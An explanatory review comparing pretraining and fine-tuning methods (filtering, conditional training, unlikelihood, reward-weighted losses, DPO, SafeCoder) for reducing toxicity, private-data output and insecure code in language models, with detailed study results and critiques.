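Without treatment, the model that saw 4chan was more toxic than the clean model on both sets of prompts. After every treatment, it was less toxic than the clean model given the same treatment. The steering results slightly overstate its advantage, because steering at the same strength raised its loss more. Medium steering of the 4chan model raised loss about as much as strong steering of the clean one. Compared at those strengths, the 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen, whose prompts concern demographic groups, but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. Direct preference optimization, which trains on people's choices between answers, gives the clearest support for the claim.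 It hardly changed the clean model's toxicity and roughly halved the 4chan model's, at nearly equal loss. Steering became less effective when 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, barely changed (31.2% without 4chan, 32.1% with 10%).

Li and colleagues attribute this to how networks store concepts. A network with more concepts than dimensions has to let some of them share directions, and in their toy network the rare concepts overlapped most with others. If toxicity shares a direction with harmless concepts, pushing the model away from toxicity damages those concepts too. In the OLMo models, classifiers that detect toxicity from individual attention heads were on average about one percentage point more accurate after training with 25% 4chan data. This fits the explanation, though the change is small compared with the differences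 in toxicity. The evidence on deliberate attacks is weaker still. Automated attack prompts succeeded 38.5% of the time against the strongly steered 4chan model and 46% of the time against the steered clean model. That difference is 15 prompts out of 200 and could be chance.

The study added an unusual amount of abuse to a corpus that had already been through a toxicity filter. It therefore shows that enriching a corpus with toxic text can help, but not that removing the small amount in ordinary web text does harm. The filtering-only arm of an experiment in *Safety Pretraining* (2025), by Maini, Goyal and colleagues, tests removal more directly. They scored web text from 0 (safest) to 5, taking the higher of two classifiers' scores, and trained one 1.7-billion-parameter model on the raw data and another on text that scored 0. Both models then had the same instruction tuning, which included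 examples of refusing harmful requests, and were fine-tuned on school mathematics problems, which tends to weaken such refusals. After that, the raw-data model complied with 38.8% of harmful requests and the filtered model with 43.8%. Their average benchmark scores were 42.8% and 42.7% respectively.

The same paper's better-known result, a fall from 38.8% to 8.4%, comes from the full recipe, which also rewrites harmful pages, adds refusals and moral lessons, and tags unsafe passages. Maini and colleagues say the filtered model did worse because it never saw unsafe patterns and so never learned how to respond to them. That is plausible, but a compliance rate doesn't measure whether a model recognizes unsafe patterns, and the five-point gap is modest.

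### Why the results differ

Ngo and colleagues come closest to presenting filtering as sufficient against toxicity, since their models became less toxic with what they call a marginal loss on benchmarks. They tested their models straight after pretraining, and the other toxicity studies agree with them at that stage. Even in Li and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on clean data was less toxic before detoxification. Filtering does worse when researchers ask a model to recognise toxicity or train it further. These later results matter more for finished products, because most people only use models that have had further training, but the results from straight after pretraining matter to anyone who releases or builds on a base model.

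The amount removed also differs. Ngo and colleagues dropped 3.7% of their corpus, and Longpre and colleagues' mildest filter, which dropped 2%, didn't hurt question answering either. The filters that did a lot of harm discarded a quarter of the data or more. None of these studies removed toxic documents from ordinary web text at a realistic rate, replaced them with the same amount of clean text, and then detoxified the filtered and unfiltered models in the same way. That experiment would separate the effect of removing toxic text from the effect of training on less text.

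Filtering may also suit some aims better than others. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text related to biological threats produced models that stayed ignorant of the subject even after tampering. It tentatively suggests that the same approach had failed for toxicity and harmful compliance because these require hardly any precise knowledge, whereas a model can't produce a dangerous protocol without having learned the details. On this view, a model trained on a corpus without insults still has the vocabulary and grammar to be insulting, and has seen fewer examples from which to learn what to avoid.

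## Five objectives compared from scratch on toxicity, private data and code style

The filtering studies compared filtered models with unfiltered ones. Korbak and colleagues also compared filtering with four methods that keep the low-scoring text: conditional training, unlikelihood, RWR and AWR. They trained models from random weights on three tasks: avoiding toxic text, avoiding private data and writing Python that follows the PEP8 style guide. For each task, they trained one model with each of the five objectives and one with plain likelihood (MLE).

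### Models, data and thresholds

Every model had the architecture of GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, and was trained on 3.32 billion tokens, about the right amount for a model of this size according to published scaling laws. The text came from 1.95 million documents in the Pile for the toxicity and private data tasks, and from 1.5 million Python files on GitHub for the code task.

Korbak and colleagues scored each sentence or line of this text with Detoxify, Scrubadub or pycodestyle. They argue that labelling takes little compute because the scorer can be much smaller than the model being trained. That would hold for a large model, but in these experiments Detoxify's network was about the same size as the language models.

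Three of the objectives need a threshold. The published thresholds are zero or positive, but rewards are never above zero, so the thresholds must apply to the misalignment score, which is the negative of the reward.

| Task | Conditional training gives the good label to | Filtering keeps documents that average | Unlikelihood penalises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Sentences scoring up to 0.00056 | Up to 0.00078 | Sentences above 0.00078 (α = 1) |
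| Private data | Sentences with no detected item | Up to 0.000286 items per character | Sentences with any detected item (α = 1) |
| Code style | Lines with no violation | Up to 0.00236 violations per character | Lines with any violation (α = 0.01) |

The toxicity thresholds were very strict. If Detoxify gave a sentence a one-in-a-thousand chance of being toxic, the sentence got the bad label and the unlikelihood penalty. Only about 5% of sentences got the good label, so a bad label meant little more than that a sentence was not among the very safest. The filters for the other two tasks were looser. A document could pass the private-data filter with roughly one detected item every 3,500 characters.

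### How conditional training works

Conditional training adds two new tokens to the vocabulary, one for good and one for bad. Before training, a program places one of them in front of every segment according to the segment's score. The model then trains on the labelled text with the ordinary likelihood loss. With $\ell^i$ for the label of segment $i$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{cond}}(x)=-\sum_i \log p(\ell^i,x^i\mid \ell^{<i},x^{<i})$$

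The model learns to predict each label from the text so far, and then to predict the segment given its label. To get acceptable text, a developer puts the good label at the start and lets the model continue.

In the earlier example, the corpus continues "So long and thanks for" with "all" 60% of the time, "the" 20%, "your" 10% and an insult 10%. If each of the four words is its own segment and the classifier labels only the insult as bad, an ideal model trained this way learns that the good label comes next 90% of the time. After the good label, it gives "all" a probability of 0.667, "the" 0.222 and "your" 0.111. After the bad label, it always writes the insult. Multiplying each label's probability by the probability of the word that follows gives back the corpus frequencies (0.9 × 0.667 = 0.60 for "all"), so the model has learned the whole distribution, split by label.

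The probabilities after the good label are the same as those that masking gave, and this holds in general. If $k(x\mid c)$ is the chance that a segment starting with token $x$ after the text $c$ will earn the good label, the ideal model's next-token distribution after that label is $d(x\mid c)\,k(x\mid c)$, scaled to add up to one, which is the masking formula. A sentence-level filter would have the same target if it could remove sentences without breaking up the documents around them. The match is only approximate, because the preceding text now contains labels too.

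The methods differ in how much text they learn from. With the toxicity threshold above, a sentence-level filter would train on about a twentieth of the corpus, or 170 million tokens if the sentences were of average length. Conditional training uses all 3.32 billion tokens. A sentence with the bad label still teaches spelling, grammar and facts, because the network uses the same parameters after either label. The drawback is that anyone who supplies the bad label can get bad text, as Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) acknowledge of a similar method in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*.

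Korbak and colleagues' models depart from this ideal in some ways. They left a random 1% of sentences unlabelled, which slightly improved the KL divergence from GPT-3 and hardly affected alignment. When they sampled from the toxicity and private-data models, they supplied the good label once, at the start, and then blocked both labels. After the first sentence, an ideal model would assign a probability of about 99% to a label. With labels blocked, it would continue as it learned to from the unlabelled 1%, which includes both good and bad sentences. The good label would therefore restrict only the first sentence of each sample. The low scores for the rest must come from the tendency of clean openings to have clean continuations, or from the label having a longer-lasting effect in a real network than in an ideal one. For code, they let the model write the good label before every line and blocked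 only the bad one, so the label applied throughout.

### Alignment and KL from GPT-3

To measure alignment, Korbak and colleagues took 4,096 samples of 10 to 128 tokens from each model, with no prompt, and averaged their misalignment scores. To measure capability, they used GPT-3 as a reference. They drew 4,096 texts $x_n$ of up to 64 tokens from it and computed

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\frac{p_{\text{GPT-3}}(x_n)}{p(x_n)}$$

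where $p$ is the model under test. The result estimates the KL divergence from GPT-3 to that model, and a lower number means that the model finds GPT-3's text less surprising. For code, they replaced GPT-3 with a version of Codex, OpenAI's code model, with 12 billion parameters. For conditional training, they put the good label in front of each text, and for code in front of each line. They found the measure sensitive to gross failures such as repetitive output.

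| Objective | Toxicity | Private data | Code style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | Lowest score, lowest KL of the five | Lowest score | Second-lowest score |
| Filtering | Second-lowest score | Second-lowest score, highest KL | Lowest score, highest KL |
| Unlikelihood | Large improvement in score | Slight improvement | Slight improvement |
| RWR and AWR | Slight improvement | Slight improvement | Slight improvement |

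The MLE model's average toxicity score was 0.0141, about 13 times the conditional model's 0.0011. Measures of the worst samples differed by a similar factor. The scores of the conditional and filtered models kept falling throughout training with no clear sign of levelling off, so longer training on more text might have widened their lead over MLE.

On toxicity, the conditional model had the lowest KL from GPT-3 of the five objectives, which implies that it didn't learn the exact boundary between good and bad sentences. A model that had learned it would, after the good label, give zero probability to any first sentence that Detoxify scores above 0.00056. Many of GPT-3's texts must open with such a sentence, and a single one would make the KL infinite. The label instead worked as a rough guide to what kind of text to write. This may be just as well, since the difference between Detoxify scores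 of 0.0005 and 0.0006 probably means nothing to a human reader.

On private data, conditional training scored 0.0013, or one detected item per 770 characters. A sample of 128 tokens is about 500 characters long, so the best model would still produce about two detected items in every three samples. Most of these are unlikely to be leaks, because Scrubadub also counts names, so even a sentence about the mayor of Paris scores badly. A model can do well on this task by writing fewer proper names, whether or not it has memorised anyone's details.

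On code style, filtering had the lowest misalignment score and conditional training the second lowest. But filtering had the highest KL, so both methods were on the Pareto frontier. A caption in the paper calls conditional training strictly optimal on this task, which contradicts the text. Conditional training was the only one of the five objectives on the frontier for all three tasks.

### Benchmarks and variety

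KL from GPT-3 is an indirect measure of ability, so Korbak and colleagues also ran benchmarks. On LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts a passage's last word, conditional training was slightly more accurate than MLE on both the toxicity and private-data tasks. Most other models were less accurate than MLE, especially those trained for the toxicity task. Unlikelihood matched MLE on private data but had very low accuracy on toxicity.

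GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, such as judging sentiment or whether one sentence follows from another. Korbak and colleagues fine-tuned each model separately on eight of these tasks, so the scores reflect what the model learned about language, not what it tends to write. The table gives the average scores, including the score of a network they trained only on the GLUE tasks, without pretraining.

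| Objective | Toxicity models | Private-data models |
|---|---|---|
| MLE | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| AWR | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| RWR | 58.2 | 70.1 |
| No pretraining | 53.4 | 53.4 |

The private-data models are too close to rank. Unlikelihood has the highest average, but most of the gaps are within one standard deviation. The standard deviations come from three fine-tuning restarts, so they don't include variation between pretraining runs. The toxicity models differ much more, and conditional training and filtering lost the least.

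The code models were evaluated on HumanEval, a set of programming problems with tests, by the chance that at least one of 10 attempts, or one of 100, passes the tests. The models trained with preference scores were further behind MLE here. Only filtering closed the gap, and only with 100 attempts. Filtering, AWR and RWR all matched or beat conditional training, and unlikelihood was consistently last.

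The filtered model had the highest KL from Codex of the five, which suggests the greatest loss of capability, but it did best on HumanEval, which tests whether the programs a model writes work. Codex writes code in many styles, including untidy ones, and a model trained mostly on tidy files will assign low probability to some of that code without being worse at programming. For code, KL from a reference model therefore seems to be a poor guide for developers choosing a method.

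Korbak and colleagues also checked whether the models had become repetitive. They measured variety across 2,048 samples by the entropy of the words used, and repetition within each sample by the share of distinct words. Unlikelihood, RWR and AWR kept about as much variety as MLE but repeated themselves slightly more. Conditional training and, to a lesser extent, filtering reduced both variety and repetition. No method caused the kind of collapse that plain reward maximisation produces in fine-tuning.

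### Adversarial prompts

Samples without a prompt don't show how a model responds to someone trying to provoke it, so Korbak and colleagues had InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that follows instructions, write prompts likely to cause bad output. Over ten rounds, they showed it examples from a growing pool of prompts, choosing the most effective ones more often. To measure how easily prompts could make the tested model produce bad output, they averaged the scores of its responses to all the prompts in the pool.

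Conditional training and filtering were among the most robust methods on all three tasks. On toxicity and private data, the conditional model scored up to ten times lower than MLE after ten rounds. But every model's score was still rising after the tenth round, so no method was safe.

Unlikelihood was by far the most robust method on toxicity but the least robust on private data, where it was the only method that didn't clearly improve on MLE. On toxicity, responses to the worst prompt the search found for each model had an average score of 0.96 for MLE, 0.16 for the conditional model and 0.008 for the unlikelihood model, whose worst prompt was the single letter "B". Unlikelihood was also the most robust on a fixed set of difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

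The margin is less impressive given how badly the same model did on LAMBADA. A model that can't follow a passage well enough to predict its last word may also be unable to continue an insult. The low threshold probably contributed to the poor LAMBADA result. The unlikelihood loss pushed down the probability of every token in any sentence that scored above 0.00078, and a great many of those sentences must have been harmless. The loss pushes hardest against the words a model predicts most confidently, so penalizing harmless sentences does the most damage to ordinary language.

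Conditional training compares less favourably with MLE on the worst prompt than on average. On private data, the worst prompt for the MLE model was the word "Twitter:", with a score of 0.036. For the conditional model, it was a list of five invented email addresses, with a score of 0.058, or one detected item for every 17 characters of the response. On code, the worst scores were 0.41 for MLE and 0.71 for conditional training, though these include violations in the prompt itself. The worst prompt is a noisy measure because it depends on which prompts InstructGPT wrote. Still, a good label at the start evidently doesn't stop the model from continuing an obvious pattern in the prompt.

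### Does the ranking survive the design?

The program that labelled the training text also graded the output and helped to choose each method's settings. This gave all the other methods an advantage over MLE, but it probably helped conditional training and filtering the most, since they learned most closely which text the program scores well. A model can lower its Detoxify score by writing about subjects that never score as toxic. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) trained models on documents labelled with their source and not with any toxicity score. Using the 2023 study's sampling and scoring procedure, it found that asking for text from Wikipedia significantly lowered the Detoxify score, even for a model trained without source labels. Some of the improvement from conditional training in the 2023 study could likewise come from a move towards drier text,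 which would also fit the conditional model's loss of variety. The improvement would still have value, but the model would have learned to write about safer subjects as well as to be civil.

Filtering accepted or rejected whole documents, while the other four methods used the score of each sentence or line. Korbak calls this an "unfortunate mismatch" in his thesis. He and his colleagues had found that conditional training worked much better with labels on segments than in earlier work, which labeled whole documents. They still filtered by document because a model trained on separate sentences would need further changes before it could write a whole document.

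Masking the loss on low-scoring segments would have solved that problem because it keeps the documents intact, but the study didn't include it. The closest run was unlikelihood training on code, where the coefficient of 0.01 made the penalty tiny. That run used the same line labels as conditional training and should have had nearly the same ideal target, but its style improved only slightly and its HumanEval results were the worst. Either the ideal target is a poor guide to what a small model learns from code, or something else went wrong in that run. The paper doesn't explain the result.

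To fill the token budget, the filtered models trained more than once on the documents left after filtering. Korbak and colleagues label them "Filtering median" in the list of models released with their code, which suggests that the threshold was the median score. If so, filtering kept half of the documents, and the models trained on each about twice.

A developer with more text could replace the rejected documents with new ones. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, with 6.9 billion parameters, needed only slightly more than one pass over their data, because the filter removed about 8% of the documents. Filtering might therefore harm a model less in a large training run than it did in 2023. Repetition can't fully explain the high KL, because the label "Filtering median" covers all three tasks but filtering had the highest KL only on private data and code. On private data, the filter more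 likely raised KL by removing documents full of names, such as news stories and biographies, which GPT-3 often writes.

On toxicity, RWR and AWR made a sixteenth as many updates as MLE because they used larger batches. The RWR model learned little from pretraining and scored about the same on two GLUE tasks as a network with no pretraining. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 56.4, compared with 57.8 without pretraining. On CoLA, which tests whether sentences are grammatical, it scored 12.7, compared with 11.3 without pretraining and 33.8 for MLE. With weights between 0.37 and 1, the RWR loss is too close to the likelihood loss to explain such a large gap between RWR and MLE.

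Smaller batches may not have fixed this. Korbak and colleagues chose the batch sizes by training loss, so smaller ones presumably did worse, possibly because large batches average out the noise from any untrained value estimate left in the RWR weights. On private data, the larger $\beta$ of 10 would have shrunk that noise, and RWR did well there with batches of 64.

The toxicity runs aren't a fair test of weighted losses. On private data and code, the weights in RWR and AWR are nearly equal, which explains both their small gains in alignment and their decent results on GLUE and HumanEval.

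PEP8 scores measure a program's style, not whether it works. The valid line `x,y=5,6` was among the worst prompts for the MLE model because of its missing spaces. All the methods except filtering lowered performance on HumanEval, which tests whether programs work. The results on this task support the claim that conditional training can teach a model to follow style rules. They don't show that it would teach a model to write correct code, which would need a scorer that measures correctness.

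Conditional training's advantage over MLE is large enough that none of these objections overturns it, at least as measured by the scores. Its lead over filtering is much less certain, because filtering came first or second on alignment in every task despite coarser labels, repeated text and a different threshold.

### Tests on larger models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of all five objectives on a larger model. When a LessWrong reader asked whether the results would change at a billion parameters, a member of Korbak's team replied that they weren't sure. They added that the steady improvement with more data might be weak evidence that the method would also scale with model size. A 2024 survey, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, found little research on how pretraining with human feedback scales with model size, more complex preferences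 or the amount of feedback.

The study by Prabhumoye and colleagues at NVIDIA comes closest to a rerun of this comparison. It compared labels with filtering on models of 357 million, 1.3 billion and 8.3 billion parameters. They split their corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each with Perspective API. One labelling method put a short instruction before a sample, such as a statement that the post was non-toxic, and the other put a line with a fixed toxicity score there. Both methods labelled 90% of the samples that scored 0.5 or more as toxic. The instruction method also labelled 90% of those below 0.1 as non-toxic. The remaining samples had no label. For the filter, they replaced the 4.14% of samples that scored 0.5 or more with the same amount of non-toxic text, so no text had to be repeated.

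The table shows the reduction, relative to an ordinary model, in the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt is toxic.

| Model | Filtering | Instruction labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average of four runs at 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters | 17% | 61% |
| 8.3 billion parameters | 19.6% | 69.5% |

Neither method lowered the models' average accuracy on five benchmarks by more than a fraction of a percent. Most of the gain from the labels depended on putting the non-toxic instruction before the prompt at generation time. In a small model, labels with the exact score to two decimal places reduced toxicity by 7%, while labels with two fixed values reduced it by 36%. This fits the 2023 choice of just two tokens.

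These results agree with the 2023 ranking and extend it to a model 67 times as large, but the comparison with filtering again uses different thresholds for the two methods. The filter was meant to keep the cleanest 96% of the text, while the non-toxic label meant a text was in roughly the cleanest third. Stricter filters, with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.35, did better than the first one but still worse than the labels. Prabhumoye and colleagues did not try even stricter filters because they would have run short of clean text to replace what they removed.

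They also tested the mismatch that Korbak regretted. A 357-million-parameter model trained without the 2.5% of documents that scored above 0.5 was 4.6% less likely to produce toxic text than its baseline. Removing individual samples and replacing them with fresh text reduced that likelihood by 16% in a model of the same size. The document filter also made the model 8% worse at detecting social bias, while the sample filter with replacement made it slightly better. Because the filters differed in both the unit of text and the use of replacement, the experiment can't separate the two effects. But it suggests that the 2023 study would have found filtering more effective if it had used smaller units and fresh text.

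Google used a version of conditional training in PaLM 2, a much larger model released in 2023. According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, labelling only a fraction of the documents was enough to reduce toxicity drastically. *Dolma* (2024) notes that Google's report leaves out the threshold and the unit of text it scored, and gives too little detail about the labels to reproduce the method.

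More recent work adds text to the training data instead of comparing losses. Maini and colleagues describe the 2023 results as coming from models in the range of 100 million parameters. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a tag inside harmful passages. During generation, a search procedure steers the model away from words after which it predicts the tag, so this prediction guides the output as the good label does in conditional training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) trained models of 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters from scratch, on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and compared ordinary text with text in which selected documents have added reflections. Both projects continue the approach of annotating bad text instead of deleting it, but neither compares its annotations with unlikelihood, RWR or AWR.

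## The same losses applied only after pretraining

Most developers start from a model that someone else has pretrained, so they can change the loss only after the model has learned to imitate its corpus. Korbak and colleagues measured how much worse the results are in this case, using the same small models and three tasks as when they compared the losses from the start of pretraining. Other groups have applied filtering, reward weights, labels and penalties to larger pretrained models, with scores from reward models or security tools.

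### Feedback in the last half or tenth of training

Korbak and colleagues took their MLE models after 1.66 billion and 2.97 billion tokens, or 50% and 90% of the full run, and trained them on the remaining tokens with each of the five objectives. They kept the same documents in the same order as before. They call this fine-tuning, but it is closer to continued pretraining. It used far more text than fine-tuning usually does, since the fine-tuning studies they cite used between 0.1% and 1.6% of the training budget.

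The table gives their scores on private data.

| Feedback used in | Tokens trained with feedback | Misalignment score | Characters per detected item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of training | 3.32 billion | 0.0013 | 770 |
| The last 50% | 1.66 billion | 0.0018 | 560 |
| The last 10% | 0.3 billion | 0.0023 | 430 |

Korbak and colleagues write that feedback throughout pretraining was two to three times more effective than the shorter fine-tuning run, but the scores they report differ by a factor of only 1.8, or 1.4 for the longer run. They also found a significant gap on toxicity, which suggests that fine-tuning came closer on code style. Adversarial prompts widened the difference on private data. The model with feedback throughout pretraining took ten rounds of prompt search to reach the score that a fine-tuned model reached after one.

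Korbak and colleagues attribute the gap to unlearning: the fine-tuned models first acquired the bad behaviour and then had to lose it. But the fine-tuned models also trained on less scored text, and the design doesn't separate the two causes. In the scores above, extending feedback from the last tenth of training to the last half multiplied the scored text by about 5.5 and lowered the score by 22%. Extending it from the last half to all of training only doubled the scored text, yet lowered the score by 28%. If only the amount of feedback mattered, the larger increase should probably have helped more, so the starting point seems to matter too.

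Differences in the optimiser's settings complicate this reading. For the longer run on private data, Korbak and colleagues used a fifth of the pretraining learning rate and twice the batch size, so each token changed the parameters less. The settings can't fully explain the gap, because there was still one on toxicity, where the conditional model had the same settings in both cases. A cleaner test would train two models on the same amount of scored text, one from random weights and one from a checkpoint.

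Conditional training has an extra disadvantage when it starts after pretraining, because the model has never seen the good and bad labels. Korbak and colleagues set the internal representation of each new label to the average of the existing tokens' representations, plus a little noise. Alignment and capability still dropped noticeably for the first 100 million tokens, which is 6% of the longer run and a third of the shorter one.

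Even so, conditional training worked well in fine-tuning, as it had in pretraining. The methods that lowered the misalignment score most also tended to benefit most from being used from the start of pretraining, so a developer using a weak method such as RWR loses little by waiting until fine-tuning.

Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the usual alignment method, but left it out because its results were not competitive with supervised fine-tuning. Their experiment therefore shows that these losses work better when used from the start of training than when added at the end, but not that they beat reinforcement learning from human feedback as developers practise it.

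### Three offline losses against reinforcement learning

Hu, Tao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2023) did include reinforcement learning in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*. They started with a model with 8 billion parameters and fine-tuned it with supervised learning on about 100,000 instructions and answers. They then trained a reward model on people's choices between answers, used it to score another 100,000 samples, and shifted and scaled the scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

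Of the three offline methods, filtering trained only on answers that scored above 0, and RWR weighted each answer by $e^{R/5}$, where $R$ is its score. The conditional method wrote the score into the prompt to one decimal place and asked for a score of 5.0 when generating answers. For comparison, Hu and colleagues trained a fourth model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. GPT-4 rated each model's answers to 160 prompts on a scale of 1 to 10.

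| Method | Average GPT-4 rating | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 6.45 | not given |
| Filtering | 6.05 | 27.5 |
| RWR | 5.62 | 64 |
| Conditional | 7.06 | 65 |
| PPO | 7.02 | 730 |

When people ranked the same answers, the conditional model and PPO came out about equal, followed by filtering, supervised fine-tuning and RWR. The conditional method used 9% of PPO's computing time, though Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they had not fully optimised their PPO system.

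RWR came last, but with $\beta=5$ the reward had little effect on the weights. An answer one standard deviation above average counted only 1.22 times as much as an average one. If the scores follow a bell curve, this weighting raises the average reward of the training data by 0.2 standard deviations, while a filter that keeps only the better half raises it by 0.8. A $\beta$ of 1.25 would have matched the filter and kept a similar effective share of the data. As in the 2023 pretraining runs on private data and code, the experiment mostly tested nearly uniform weights. RWR probably fell below its starting point because some of the samples came from the reward model's training pairs, which include answers that people rejected, and with nearly equal weights the model learned to imitate those too.

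The conditional model could learn from the same poor answers because their labels distinguished them from better ones. When Hu and colleagues asked it how to manage time better, it produced a list of tips with a score of 5.0 in the prompt, a question about what the user needed to do with 0.0, and an unrelated request for Python code with −5.0. Most training samples scored between −2.5 and 2.5, so the model had hardly ever seen the label that worked best. It could extrapolate because it had already learned in pretraining that 5 is more than 2. The good and bad tokens used in pretraining have no such numerical meaning, and there is no label better than "good".

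The evaluation has weaknesses that may favour the conditional model. GPT-4 saw all five answers in one prompt, and the published template puts the conditional model's answer first. The template also asks GPT-4 to consider the level of detail, which may count against short answers such as the RWR model's "Technological progress", its full reply to a question about whether jobs or technological progress should come first. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4, with a simple prompt, preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. The human raters judged richness, clarity and friendliness but not truthfulness. Asked how many text messages people send per minute, the conditional model answered 200 million, while PPO's figures work out at about 49 million. At least one answer was wrong, but the evaluation did not require the raters or GPT-4 to check which.

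### An unlikelihood baseline that isn't quite unlikelihood

Rafailov and colleagues used a penalty on rejected answers as a baseline for direct preference optimization (DPO). In their first task, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews had to continue reviews in a positive tone. For each of 25,000 openings, they sampled four continuations and ranked them with a sentiment classifier, which gave six pairs per opening. They tried the baseline with four penalty strengths, from 0.05 to 1. DPO earned more reward than every other method, including this baseline, at any given KL divergence from the starting model.

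They left the baseline out of the two harder tasks, summarising forum posts and answering users, because it produced mostly meaningless text. One sampled summary was the word "girl" followed by "when" repeated over and over. They blame this on minimising a likelihood without any constraint.

The baseline is named after the 2019 unlikelihood loss and cites it, but the appendix describes a different formula, which maximises $\log p$ of the preferred answer and minimises $\log p$ of the rejected one. Minimising $\log p$ is gradient ascent, which, unlike the unlikelihood loss, keeps strongly lowering a token's probability after the token has become rare. The gibberish is therefore evidence against unbounded penalties, not against the unlikelihood loss that Korbak and colleagues used in pretraining.

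The gradient of DPO supports this explanation. It also raises the preferred answer and lowers the rejected one, but multiplies both by

$$\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l)-\hat r(y_w)\big),\qquad \hat r(y)=\beta\log\frac{p(y)}{a(y)}$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, $a$ the starting model and $\sigma$ the logistic function. At the start of training both values of $\hat r$ are zero, so the factor is 0.5. Once the preferred answer is ahead by 4, the factor is 0.018 and the pair has almost no further effect. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this factor can make the model degenerate.

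They also trained models on only the preferred answer in each pair, which amounts to filtering. On summaries, this didn't significantly improve on the starting model. In Hu and colleagues' study, filtering also performed about as well as supervised fine-tuning. GPT-4 rated it lower, but humans ranked it higher.

### Penalising the insecure part of a program

For a loss on code, security is a more useful target than style. In *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, He, Vero and colleagues (2024) used pairs of programs that do the same job, one with a vulnerability and one without. In one pair, the only difference is that the insecure program generates a 1,024-bit encryption key and the secure one a 2,048-bit key. Their method, SafeCoder, marks the tokens that differ between the two versions, about 9% of the total on average. It applies the likelihood loss to the marked tokens in the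 secure version and the unlikelihood loss to those in the insecure one, and masks the rest.

This avoids two problems that unlikelihood had in pretraining. The penalty applies to "1024" rather than to every token of the line, so it doesn't suppress harmless code. The likelihood term also trains the model to write "2048" in its place.

SafeCoder mixes these pairs with ordinary instruction tuning. He et al. tested it on six models by asking for 100 programs in each of 60 situations that invite a vulnerability, then checking the programs with CodeQL, a tool that analyses code for security flaws. Between 59% and 70% of the programs were secure after ordinary instruction tuning, compared with between 89% and 93% after SafeCoder. They also tested the method with parts removed on two of the models, StarCoder-1B, which specialises in code, and Phi-2, a general model with 2.7 billion parameters. HumanEval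 here is the percentage of programming problems solved in one attempt.

| Training | StarCoder-1B, secure programs | StarCoder-1B, HumanEval | Phi-2, secure programs | Phi-2, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 62.9% | 20.4 | 69.9% | 48.3 |
| SafeCoder without the masks | 79.9% | 20.1 | 80.3% | 47.1 |
| SafeCoder without unlikelihood | 87.0% | 19.3 | 79.0% | 46.7 |
| Full SafeCoder | 92.1% | 19.4 | 90.9% | 46.1 |

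Both the masks and the penalty helped, and the penalty had almost no effect on HumanEval scores. The full method, however, lowered those scores by 0.9 to 2.7 points in all six models, a drop that He and colleagues call negligible.

The improvement was mostly limited to the kinds of vulnerability in the training data. On other kinds, one of four models improved by about ten points, two hardly changed and one got four points worse. The researchers used CodeQL both to select the training pairs and to evaluate the method. They left out programs that would not parse or compile, so broken code didn't count against a model's security score.

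A successor, *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025), replaces the two losses with a preference loss on the tokens that differ between the secure and insecure versions of a program. Models trained with only this loss learned to write incoherent code or code that doesn't parse, which a security analyser can count as secure. Adding an ordinary likelihood loss on the remaining tokens of the secure version fixed this. According to a survey, *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), the resulting method reduced security issues by 19–40% and improved general code quality.

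Insecure examples may not be necessary, however. *Secure-Instruct* (2025) used language models to write new training examples for secure coding. Across four models, training on secure code alone was consistently better than adding vulnerable code, and it beat SafeCoder. This seems to contradict the SafeCoder result, where removing the penalty lowered security by 5 to 12 points. But the two projects used different data, and a penalty may help most when secure examples are scarce, as in SafeCoder, which had only 1,268 pairs.

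### Masking tokens that undo safety training

Masking can also help preserve a model's refusals of harmful requests during later fine-tuning, which can weaken them even if the new data look harmless. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the largest shifts towards unsafe behaviour came in the first few tokens of a response, where the model starts either to refuse or to comply. Masking the first five tokens of every training response made the model safer but worse at the task it was being trained on.

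They therefore score every token with two reference models, one trained on harmful answers and the other on useful ones. The score is the token's loss under the useful model minus its loss under the harmful one. A token with a probability of 0.5 under the harmful model and 0.05 under the useful one has a score of 2.3. They mask the highest-scoring fraction of tokens and train on the rest. They report that this produced a safer and more useful model than removing whole examples. This agrees with the SafeCoder ablation, where the loss also worked better on selected tokens than on whole texts.

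### From fine-tuning back to pretraining

Conditional training did well in both settings, which makes it less likely that its 2023 lead came from the small model or the particular classifiers. RWR ranked low in both, but its weights were also nearly flat in both. Fine-tuning results for filtering and unlikelihood are harder to apply to pretraining, because these losses can stop a model from learning things that a pretrained model already knows. When Hu and colleagues discarded roughly half of their answers, their model had already trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. The same filter in pretraining would remove text from which a model learns facts and grammar. Likewise, SafeCoder's penalty barely affected programming ability in models that could already program, while the unlikelihood model trained from scratch on code had the worst HumanEval results of the five.

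High-quality scores are also hard to produce at scale. He and colleagues searched 145 million code changes and could verify only 1,211 security fixes, or about one in 120,000. That is enough for a fine-tuning set but not for a pretraining corpus, which developers have to label with cheaper, less accurate classifiers.

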